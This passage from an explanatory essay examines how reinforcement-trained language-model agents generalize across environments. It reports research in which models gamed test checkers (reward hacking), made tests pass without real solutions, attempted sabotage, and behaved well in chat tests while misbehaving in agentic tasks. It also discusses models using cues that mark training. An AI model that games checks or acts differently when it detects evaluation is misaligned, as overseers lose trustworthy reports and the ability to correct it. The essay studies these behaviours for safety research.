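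After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's score in WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on a list of valid actions at each step, which only BabyAI provides. If so, the list is a spurious cue that training on more BabyAI levels could not expose, since every level includes it. But the explanation is probably incomplete, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

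Adding an environment doesn't necessarily help either. A 7B agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, and further training in BabyAI reduced this to 23.0. The order of training also mattered. Agents trained in BabyAI before SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10.0 points higher in AlfWorld than agents trained in the reverse order.

A simpler environment can transfer better if it removes a shortcut. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained search agents on questions about fictional people, such as "Who is the sister of a friend of Alice's parent?" A program wrote all the articles and questions, so the model could not rely on facts it remembered from pretraining. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on two matched sets of questions, one about real facts and one with invented names in place of the real ones. The score measures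 word overlap with the correct answer.

| | Real facts | Invented counterparts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| After training in fictional worlds | 39.1 | 40.6 | −1.5 |

Training on real Wikipedia questions maintained or widened the gap, because agents could rely on memory instead of searching. It still led to better results on the older benchmarks that use the same edition of Wikipedia. Memory fails on every question in the fictional worlds, so they work like a training mixture of only distinguishing levels.

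Kabra and colleagues also found that questions identifying a person by rare attributes hurt transfer. The agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, which returned the right article at once, so they got the reward without learning to break a question into steps.

All of these scores measure capability. The checker records whether an agent completed the task, and an agent whose goal is to help the user completes it just as well as one whose goal is a high score. Training in more environments can therefore raise accuracy in unseen ones without determining the agent's goal. Most of the models were also small, at 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders see only what the leading laboratories publish about their training.

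### Behaviour that depends on the context

Experiments on reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker, bear more directly on the question of goals. For example, a model might make a program's tests pass without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a pretrained model documents about such tricks and then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage.

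They then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions such as editing files. This closely parallels the coloured digits. If every safety prompt is a chat, "behave well" and "behave well in chats" earn the same reward, and training has left out the distinguishing level, an agentic task. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked, which supports the invariance argument, again provided that the training includes cases where the two rules differ.

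Other experiments have found a weaker link between cheating and wider misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found some of the effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a partial replication from the UK AI Security Institute, but the rates of misbehaviour were low and the error bars fairly wide. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned context-specific tricks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did little else differently beyond seeking reward where that was fairly easy. That model learned from reinforcement learning alone, without the documents about tricks, which may be why the results differ.

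How far a learned behavior generalizes can also depend on the starting model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. After supervised training on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized the cheating to other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

Any cue that marks a situation as training could divide behaviour in the same way as the chat format. If every training task has a recognizable layout and an automatic checker, then "do the task properly" and "do the task properly when there is a checker" earn the same reward, and adding new tasks with the same layout doesn't distinguish them. A mouse could in principle learn such a cue too, but a language model has read about tests and grading, so it needs much less training to use one.

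### What pretraining changes

A mouse agent trained from scratch in a maze has no concept of cheese until training builds one. A pretrained language model already has concepts of tasks, graders, cheating and what a person probably meant, so reinforcement learning may only have to change which of them guides its behaviour. This could favour the intended goal, since a task written in plain words describes that goal directly. But the model also already has the concept of "what the checker accepts", and a flawed checker rewards acting on it.

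Pretraining also makes early success more likely, so the learnability score should overlook fewer tasks. A language model will often have some chance of doing the intended thing on its first attempt, because people do it in the text it was trained on. Occasional successes give a task a nonzero learnability score and give the model a reward to learn from. This advantage can shrink as training continues. Sancaktar and colleagues observe that a model's answers become less varied during reinforcement learning, so it may stop trying a rare alternative before any task rewards it.

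A model's prior knowledge also affects how much it gains from the same training. Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with Absolute Zero. The version with extra pretraining on code started 3.6 points lower in mathematics but finished 0.7 points higher. Among the coding versions, the overall gain rose with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The number of training environments is therefore a poor guide to the outcome without a description of the starting model.

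It is hard to tell which environments are new to a language model. Zeng and colleagues kept 50 environments out of reinforcement learning, but many of the problem types in those environments come from well-known puzzles and programming competitions, which the pretraining text probably covers. As with pretrained image classifiers, a good score on them may partly reflect what the model already knew.

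Language-model agents differ most clearly from maze agents and photograph classifiers in that developers can change what a behaviour means to the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions describe reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Golechha and colleagues' replication found low rates of misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the method works elsewhere. If it does, two models could train in the same environments, with the same reward and much the same behaviour, and still generalize differently because of a sentence in their instructions. The number of environments could not explain that difference.
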